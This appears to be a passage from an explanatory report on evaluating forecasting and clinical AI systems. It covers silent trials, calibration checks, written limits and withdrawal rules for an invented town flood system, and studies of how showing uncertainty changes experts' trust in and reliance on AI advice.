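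The researchers calculated in advance that they needed 100 cases to distinguish a ROC area of 0.80 from one of 0.60. The model's ROC area was 0.77, compared with 0.76 on older records, so its discrimination appeared to hold in live use, though the 95% interval was wide (0.66 to 0.87). Both the model and the doctors tended to do worse with patients aged 67 or over, but half of a 100-case trial is too few cases to measure the difference well.

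The trial also exposed practical problems. Nurses or other staff usually placed the orders, so a prediction displayed during ordering would not have reached the doctor. A software update changed the names of medicines partway through the trial. One of the model's strongest predictors was a drug that doctors commonly prescribe during leukaemia and lymphoma treatment, which suggests that the model sometimes relied on what doctors already suspected. A hospital that prescribes the drug for other conditions would need its own trial.

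*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a test of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months in 2024, the researchers recorded the model's predictions for 1,052 admissions without showing them to clinicians, and analysed the results by month. They measured accuracy, precision, sensitivity and the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. These measures suit predictions that place patients in categories, but they would not reveal miscalibrated probabilities.

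*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* says that the length of a trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. About half of the Stanford tests found a mutation, so 100 cases supplied about 50 events. The town would need about 5,000 daily forecasts, or almost 14 years, to record 50 floods. If floods come in groups of three, a one-year trial has a 30% chance of containing none. *AI as an intervention* suggests scoring an earlier outcome correlated with the one that matters. The town could again use a lower river level, although this may understate errors in the flood forecasts.

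A short trial is more useful for finding faults in daily operation. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends keeping the model unchanged during the trial and recording delays, missing data and how often patients fall outside the group the model supports. If one forecast in 50 arrives late, a year of daily forecasts will probably include about seven late ones, whether or not the river floods.

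Nath and colleagues think weather services may have to make real-time verification their main standard for judging whether a model is ready. Developers keep training AI models on more recent data, so fewer past years remain for a fair test. In Nath and colleagues' own study, some of the test years overlapped with data used to fine-tune the AI models. The researchers also want the checks to continue after a model enters service, because an upgrade to the physics-based system that supplies its starting data can make an unchanged AI model worse. Real-time checks can produce results within a season or two for ordinary rain, but a town that floods on 1% of days will still have to rely partly on old records.

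Some tests let experts see the forecasts as they arrive. StormScope's developers report that forecasters evaluated it for five weeks at the Hazardous Weather Testbed, a US programme for trying out new forecasting tools. The forecasters gave it a median quality score of 8 out of 10 over 111 evaluations, and clearly preferred it to WoFSCast, an AI imitation of a physics-based storm model called WoFS. They did not directly compare StormScope with WoFS itself, and a quality score doesn't measure calibration.

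### The experts' own probabilities

A system can score well and still forecast no better than the experts who will use it. To compare them, experts can write down their own probability for each case before they see the system's forecast or the outcome. The operator then scores both sets of probabilities on the same cases. Without a written record, experts may later remember being more worried about a flood than they were.

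The Stanford researchers asked doctors for their estimates before the test results came back. Estimates from the doctors who had ordered the tests had a ROC area of 0.78, almost the same as the model's 0.77, although these doctors had met the patients and could read notes that the model could not. Another specialist, who only reviewed the records, scored 0.72. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference between any two of these scores.

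The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering doctor | 0.36 | 0.25–0.50 |
| Average of ordering doctor and second doctor | 0.26 | 0.13–0.40 |
| Average of ordering doctor and model | 0.21 | 0.09–0.35 |

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The averages look better than the doctor alone, but the intervals overlap. The intervals are also too wide to come from 100 independent cases, so the scores may cover fewer cases, perhaps only those in which the doctor and the model disagreed. The average of two opposing forecasts is close to 50%, so in such cases it would score about 0.25 even if both forecasts were uninformative.

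The doctors chose from six ranges, from below 10% to above 90%. These ranges suited a test that is positive about half the time, but they would not work for floods, because the lowest range would cover risks of both 0.2% and 5%. The town could instead offer choices such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%.

Some of the bot builders also compared their bots' answers with their own forecasts. Others examined a bot's answer closely only when it differed greatly from human forecasts, so they could miss errors that the bot and the humans shared. Disagreement becomes harder to interpret as systems improve, because the system may be right. Experts' probabilities are useful for comparison, but only the outcomes can show which forecasts were better.

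### Limits on use and a rule for withdrawal

Experts should turn the results of these checks into written limits on a system's use. In the Korean study, Kim and colleagues estimated that the model bases each prediction on radar data from within about 150 km. Rain moving at 60 km an hour covers that distance in two and a half hours, so they suspect that its forecasts for three or more hours ahead are guesses. Its F1 score for heavy rain falls from 0.604 at one hour to 0.326 at three and 0.126 at six. A forecasting office could reasonably limit the model to forecasts up to two hours ahead, even if its average score over all six hours looked acceptable.

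AICON tends to underestimate strong winds and tropical cyclones, and after about 72 hours it produces false heavy rain at some points along coasts. So an office could let forecasters use it for everyday weather over the next three days but require a second source for storm warnings and for coastal rain forecasts more than three days ahead.

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* predicts that some models will have a limited life, because clinical practice changes or the models deteriorate beyond repair. A rule for withdrawing a model should therefore name who can stop the forecasts, what evidence they need, such as a drift alarm or a failed sensor, and what method will replace the forecasts. Approval should also lapse when the developer changes the model, because the track record comes from the old version.

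### Familiarity and memorable cases

One objection to involving experts in this way is that familiarity can create trust without evidence. AICON began running around the clock on 2 September 2025 and entered full operation on 2 March 2026. During those six months, DWD's forecasters assessed it almost daily against ICON and other models. According to Göcke and colleagues, this was meant to let forecasters learn the model's properties, build trust in this new kind of model and collect feedback for its developers. DWD also scored AICON against observations, but it did not measure the forecasters' assessments quantitatively.

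Daily use can mislead people about rare events. Over a similar 181-day period, the town's forecasters would expect about two flood days. Forecasts of 0.2% and 0.02% would both look right on almost all the other days. The forecasters could become very comfortable with the system without learning which number was closer to the true probability.

Consistency can have a similar effect. AICON's forecasts for a given day changed less erratically from one run to the next than ICON's did, and Göcke and colleagues note that forecasters may find such forecasts more trustworthy. But consistent forecasts aren't necessarily accurate, since a constant forecast of 1% would also be perfectly consistent.

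The German forecasters still learned useful things from experience. They found AICON about as good as ICON for everyday weather over Germany and central Europe. They also noticed that it handled rain along weather fronts better than convective showers, overstated the influence of mountains and underestimated strong winds. Measurements confirmed their impression that its forecasts were smoother than ICON's. But they mainly looked at the first three days of each forecast, so they were unlikely to find the false coastal rain that appears later. If they had recorded a score or a probability each day, others could check how many cases each impression was based on.

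Experts may also give a few vivid cases more weight than the statistics. Suppose a forecaster remembers one flood that followed a 40% forecast and concludes that 40% was right. A flood is 0.40/0.165, or 2.4, times as likely at a true rate of 40% as at 16.5%, but about three dry days after the same forecast would cancel that evidence. The full record of 33 floods and 167 dry days favours 16.5% by more than 5,000 to 1, even if every three cases count as one. This ratio slightly overstates the evidence, because the town calculated 16.5% from the same record.

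A single case can justify stopping a system if it shows how the system fails. For example, if a replay shows that the system forecast a 0.2% chance of flooding because a rain gauge had stopped sending data, the town doesn't need 30 more examples before it stops using the system.

### A sign-off for the flood system

The town can put the results of all these checks on one page. The replay and silent-trial results in this example are invented.

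| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Chance that the river will pass 3.5 metres at the town gauge tomorrow |
| Track record | 10,000 days and 100 floods. Floods followed 0.3% of the lowest forecasts, 5% of the middle ones and 16.5% of the highest |
| Correction | The highest forecast changes from 40% to 16.5%. The others stay at 0.2% and 5% |
| Weakest group | Summer storms, with 1 flood after 20 of the highest forecasts |
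| Replays | Ten floods and ten days of heavy rain without a flood, all chosen by rule. Before one flood, a rain gauge was silent and the system still forecast 0.2% |
| Silent trial | 365 forecasts, of which 361 arrived on time. One flood lasted three days, which is too little to test calibration |
| Forecasters' own probabilities | Recorded on the same 365 days. One flood cannot show who is better, so recording continues |
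| Permitted use | Putting staff on call and closing the riverside car park. No evacuation on this forecast alone |
| Question the record cannot answer | How likely is a flood when more rain falls than on any day in the record? |
| Withdrawal | The duty forecaster stops the forecasts if a gauge fails or the drift alarm sounds, and warns whenever the river passes 3 metres |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when the model or its weather data change |
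| Signatures | Chief forecaster and emergency manager |

The permitted uses depend on how precisely the town knows the risk. A precaution is worth taking if its cost, divided by the loss it would prevent, is lower than the chance of a flood. After one of the highest forecasts, that chance is between about 8% and 28%, allowing for floods that come in groups. Closing the car park is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 8% of the damage it would prevent, and too expensive if it costs more than 28%. Between those values, the record is not precise enough to show whether closing it is worthwhile.

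None of the 100 floods followed a day of rain heavier than any on record, so no score or recalibration method based on them can show whether the forecasts would be reliable after such a day. The system would still issue one of its three numbers. Until the town has evidence from retraining tests or similar rivers, the duty forecaster should mark the forecast as unverified and base any warning on the river level. The emergency manager should initial that line separately, because the town would be accepting a risk that nobody has measured.

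## Showing uncertainty to experts and measuring how they use it

The town has lowered its highest forecast from 40% to 16.5%, and its duty forecasters now have to act on the new number. People are often said to trust forecasts more when the uncertainty is shown. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) suggested in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* that this may be because a forecast seems more correct if the weather falls within the range it gave. By that reasoning, a range of 0 to 10 metres for tomorrow's river level would earn more trust than a narrower one, but it would be too wide to help forecasters decide whether to close a car park. A test of showing uncertainty therefore needs to measure people's decisions as well as their trust.

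### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by recording what people do with the advice. Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat remotely. Participants gave a familiar scoring rule an average trust rating of 4.95 and two AI displays 4.65 and 4.62. Higher agreement with the AI was associated with lower trust. The AI's advice was always correct, so the experiment could not show whether participants would have followed wrong advice.

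In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 68 health professionals, 59 of them nurses, each evaluate 21 short clinical cases. They examined both the participants' trust and whether they accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation.

Agreement with a model is hard to interpret alone, because the expert may have held the same view from the start. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording the expert's own answer, showing the model's advice and then recording the final answer. Two measures use only the cases in which the expert and the model disagreed and one of them was right:

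- Relative AI reliance is how often experts who were wrong adopted the model's correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance is how often experts who were right kept their answer when the model was wrong.

Someone who always follows the model scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. On yes-or-no questions, a person who follows advice at random has scores that add up to about 100%, however often they follow it. A total well above 100% suggests that people can tell good advice from bad.

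The remaining comparison is between the accuracy of the person and model together and the accuracy of each alone.

### Higher trust with worse decisions

In an invented example, the town's forecasters judge whether each of 100 past days of high water ended in a flood, as about half did. The forecasters alone are right on 75 days, and the system's yes-or-no call is right on 80. They then use the system with two displays, one of which adds a confidence score.

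| Measure | Call only | Call with confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Agreement when the system was right | 71 of 80 | 73 of 80 |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrong answers corrected after good advice | 9 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Right answers kept despite bad advice | 10 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Correct final decisions | 81 of 100 | 77 of 100 |

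The confidence score raised both trust and overall agreement, but most of the extra agreement was with wrong advice. Evaluators who measured only trust and overall agreement would have mistaken the score for a success. The forecasters and the system together did better than either alone when the forecasters saw only the system's call. When they also saw the confidence score, they would have done better to follow the system every time.

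### Counting the cost of decisions

Hullman and colleagues propose comparing people's average loss with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They object to judging a decision by whether it turned out to be correct, because a sensible decision can have a bad outcome and some errors do more harm than others.

Suppose closing the riverside car park costs $1,000 and prevents $10,000 of damage if the river floods. Closing it is worthwhile when the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. The table uses the flood system's 10,000 past days.

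| Rule | Days closed | Floods with the car park open | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never close | 0 | 100 | $100 |
| Close after a forecast of 16.5% | 200 | 67 | $87 |
| Close after a forecast of 5% or 16.5% | 1,000 | 27 | $127 |

The forecasts can save at most $13 a day in this decision. A forecaster who acts on every 5% forecast catches many more floods but loses more money than someone with no forecasts. The town can calculate the same average for its real forecasters and see where they fall between $87 and $100, or whether they do worse.

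The ideal is different when an expert has information that the model lacks. Hullman and colleagues point out that a probability can be calibrated for the model's inputs but wrong for a person who has further information. A duty forecaster who has seen a blocked culvert may be right to override a 5% forecast of flooding. Measuring reliance by how often experts agree with the system would count that override as a failure.

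### Experiments with the public

Some of the best support for showing uncertainty comes from research on weather decisions. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked participants to decide whether to salt roads based on forecasts of overnight low temperatures. Participants trusted the forecasts more and took protective action more often when the forecast errors were small. Including uncertainty in the forecasts improved their decisions and reduced the effect of forecast errors.

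People also respond to uncertainty expressed without a number. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, ran three preregistered experiments with 923 non-experts, who played an electrical grid operator in an area at risk of wildfire. Each participant saw wind forecasts with a 50% interval and decided whether to switch off the power. A correct choice earned 5 cents, switching off cost 2 cents, and leaving the power on in dangerous wind cost 10 cents. These payments made switching off the better choice when the chance of dangerous wind exceeded 35%.

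Adding a note that forecasters had low or high confidence in the forecast changed participants' decisions, and several designs using icons, colour or other visual cues had similar effects. However, the researchers had matched the outcomes to the probabilities in the charts. If the confidence notes added no information about the outcomes, reacting to them could not have improved decisions on average. The experiments therefore show that people use such notes, but don't establish whether the notes help them. Fygenson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people acted more cautiously when the chart showed a 95% interval instead of a 50% one. The wider interval is more likely to cross the danger line, even though the forecast is the same.

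Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, randomly assigned 192 people without medical jobs to four groups of 48. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, an older language model, which answered exactly half of them correctly. One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty. The other three saw it as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

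| Display | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading on words significantly raised agreement with the AI, but by about 6 percentage points for right and wrong answers alike, so it didn't help people tell them apart. Because the AI was right half the time, the gain from accepting more right answers was cancelled out by the loss from accepting more wrong ones. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the shading would raise their accuracy from about 79% to 84%, but always agreeing with that AI would give 90%.

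The scores for each step had a different effect. Participants followed links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% when no uncertainty was shown, and ran fewer web searches. They seem to have used the scores instead of checking the answer independently. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The three displays used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the level of detail might not be the only reason their effects differed.

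### Experiments with professionals

Professionals, including physicians, can rely on advice too much or too little. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 answers that 46 physicians gave with and without a language model. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who had been right resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but when they had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up their answer about a third of the time. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by almost five to one, though the same habits would have done more harm with a less accurate model.

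Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* mostly ignored the AI, and their diagnostic accuracy hardly improved. They adopted correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) in which they had been wrong. They kept their right answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%) in which the AI was wrong, but this does not by itself show that they could tell when to reject its advice, because someone who always ignored the AI would score 100%.

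A useful display of uncertainty must help the physicians resist bad advice and the dermatologists accept good advice. Experiments with such displays have been small. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with help from a model that showed an uncertainty score. Six of the model's nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with the wrong ones in 12 of 30 responses. The experiment had no control condition without scores, so it does not show whether the scores made agreement with errors more or less common. Three of the wrong predictions came with low uncertainty, which would have encouraged the experts to accept them.

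Wang and colleagues then showed the experts which parts of the image contributed to the uncertainty. The experts' confidence generally rose for correct predictions with low uncertainty and fell for wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four responses, confidence in a wrong prediction rose because the explanation matched the expert's own doubts. The researchers measured these changes by asking the experts about their confidence, not by recording a new diagnosis.

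Even a standard display of uncertainty can be hard for professionals to read. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of nursing demand and staff absences with 12 ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses at a hospital. All 16 participants used the forecasts with and without shaded 95% intervals. They found the days that needed a staffing change with an F1 score of at least 0.94 on every display (1 is perfect). But with the intervals, they scored only 0.38 at finding the days with the lowest uncertainty and 0.31 at finding those with the highest.

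Many participants looked for the peak or trough of the shaded band instead of its width, even though a note explained how to read it. Some who understood the band still saw no use for it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested planning extra staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

Participants' average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 out of 7 without the intervals to 3.94 with them, while trust scores did not differ significantly. Lower confidence can be appropriate if a forecast is uncertain. Here it probably reflected confusion at least in part, because so many participants misread the intervals. The researchers had also drawn the intervals by hand to suit the tasks. Average confidence rose to 4.44 when they added a comparison of past forecasts with what happened, but the increase was not significant. Participants always saw that version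 last, so practice could also explain the increase.

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of an AI model's outlines of diseased areas on scans. Showing them the model's uncertainty raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust and speed don't measure whether the physicians still caught the model's errors, and a faster review is an improvement only if they did.

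### Explanations and the reviews

Explanations of the advice can also raise trust or confidence without improving decisions. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers to choose places to patrol with the help of an AI system. The officers received no explanation, a text explanation, a visual one or both. The explanations included a confidence percentage and the reasons for the prediction. Text and visuals together raised the officers' trust but did not lead to better decisions. With only about three officers in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. No form of explanation produced appropriate trust among 180 lay participants either.

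*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) similarly found that 16 clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses rose significantly, but their accuracy did not.

Rollwagen and colleagues used eye tracking to study how explanations affect checking. In a second task, their participants accepted about 4.4 of six scheduling suggestions without explanations and 4.5 with them. With explanations, they spent more of their time looking at the suggestions, and the typical share of time spent looking at the schedule itself fell from 71% to 64%. The explanations may have replaced some of the checking they were supposed to support.

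Reviews find more positive results. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. These counts give small studies the same weight as large ones. Some of the improvements may also come from the AI's advice rather than the explanation, because at least one study measured their combined effect.

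*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, reports that 10 of 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases. It also describes clinicians whose trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the AI was performing within its expected limits. This is a good reason to tell the town's forecasters that about five out of six forecasts of 16.5% should end without a flood. A forecaster who knows this has less reason to count each day without a flood as a failure.

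### Whether a prediction set tells people what to do

Hullman and colleagues argue that a prediction set doesn't give people enough information to decide what to do, because it lists possible outcomes without their probabilities. People can work out the best choice from a calibrated probability and how bad each possible mistake would be, but if they only have a set, they have to supply the missing probabilities themselves.

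Suppose a doctor thinks disease A has probability 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6, and then receives a 95% set containing B and C. Reasonable-looking ways of reading the set give different answers.

| How the doctor reads the set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the set 95% and divides it according to the earlier probabilities | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| Treats the listed diseases as equally likely and ignores the rest | 0% | 50% | 50% |
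| Uses records of past patients with the same set (invented) | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The last row would be the doctor's best guide if there were enough records. It is compatible with the 95% guarantee because the guarantee applies only to the average over all sets.

In a 2025 result that Hullman and colleagues discuss, Kiyani and co-authors gave one answer to the objection. They proved that a set is enough for a person who knows only its coverage and wants to guard against bad outcomes. That person should find the worst outcome in the set for each action, then choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If untreated C is far more dangerous than unnecessary treatment, the doctor should treat C.

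This rule works only if the set includes the danger. The 95% sets built earlier from the town's flood forecasts covered none of the 100 floods, so a cautious official who planned only for the listed outcomes would never have prepared for one. Hullman and colleagues accept that caution may be reasonable in medicine but note that it does not suit every decision.

Sets may also help people in practice, even if theory doesn't specify how to use them. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested this in a preregistered randomised trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets, which grow when the model is less certain, than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. The varying size seems to give people useful information. But this comparison was between two kinds of set, so it doesn't show that a set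 is better than a probability.

People also use sets in different ways. Hullman and colleagues describe another experiment in which some participants formed their own judgment and then checked whether it was in the set, while others started from the set. Clinicians in interviews spoke of using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. A set could work well for that purpose if it reliably included those conditions, which may require a separate coverage target for each.

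### Comparing the formats

Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier research in which the wording "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong AI answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Rollwagen and colleagues cite earlier research in which giving uncertainty as a frequency, such as 17 times in 100, helped people rely on AI more appropriately in a skin cancer screening task.

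| Format | Participants | What improved | What did not improve, or remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Five medical experts (Wang and colleagues) | Unknown, because there was no comparison without scores | Experts still agreed with 40% of wrong predictions |
| 95% interval on a chart | 16 hospital staff (Rollwagen and colleagues) | Nothing significant | Understanding was poor and confidence fell |
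| Prediction set | People in a randomised trial (Cresswell and colleagues) | Accuracy, compared with fixed-size sets | Whether sets beat probabilities |
| Shading on words | Lay users (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers also rose |
| Source of the uncertainty | Five medical experts (Wang and colleagues) | Stated confidence, when the uncertainty score was a good guide | Final decisions |

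These results don't support a ranking of formats, because the participants, tasks and measures differ and only some of the experiments compared the accuracy of decisions. The town's decisions depend on whether a flood is likely enough to justify a cost, so a calibrated number has the advantage that the forecaster can compare it directly with the ratio of cost to damage. A frequency expresses the same number and may be easier to use. The town could add the recommended action, because some of the hospital staff understood the uncertainty but did not know what to do with it.

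### When the displayed uncertainty is wrong

Expressing a miscalibrated probability more clearly can make decisions worse. Suppose a temporary flood barrier costs $2,500 to put up and prevents $10,000 of damage, so it is worth using only when the chance of a flood is above 25%. A forecaster who believes the original 40% forecasts would put it up on 200 days in 10,000 and lose an average of $117 a day, compared with $100 for never putting it up. A sceptical colleague who ignores the forecasts would make better decisions, so low trust is appropriate here.

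Hullman and colleagues note that the expected calibration error (ECE) sets an upper limit, though often a loose one, on the loss from trusting miscalibrated probabilities. For a choice like this, the extra loss is at most the ECE multiplied by the damage that the action would prevent. The original flood system has an ECE of 0.0056, which gives a limit of $56 a day, while the actual extra loss is $17. The limit is more than half of the average flood damage of $100 a day, even though the ECE is small.

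Correcting the probabilities can mislead experienced forecasters who had already learned to discount them. Someone who was used to reading 40% as about 16% might apply the same discount to the corrected forecast and read 16.5% as about 7%. That forecaster would leave the car park open when the true chance justified closing it. The town should therefore explain the correction and show the old and new numbers side by side for a while.

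### Testing the display before using it

The town can test a new display on past days before using it in live warnings, with each forecaster seeing different days for each version, in random order. It is hardest to measure how often forecasters keep a right answer when the system is wrong, because a good system is seldom wrong. In the invented exercise, forecasters started with the right answer and the system was wrong on only 13 of the 100 days. They kept their answer on four of those days, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 61%.

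Detecting a fall from 77% to 60% would take roughly 115 such days for each display, which means testing each one on about 900 days. Ten forecasters could share that work, although their answers for the same storm would not be independent. The town could shorten the test by including a larger share of days on which the system was wrong, as Villavicencio and colleagues did when they made half of the AI's answers wrong. It would then have to weight the results by how often the system is wrong in normal use. Forecasters may become more suspicious than usual if they notice how many errors the test contains, which would make the display look safer than it is.
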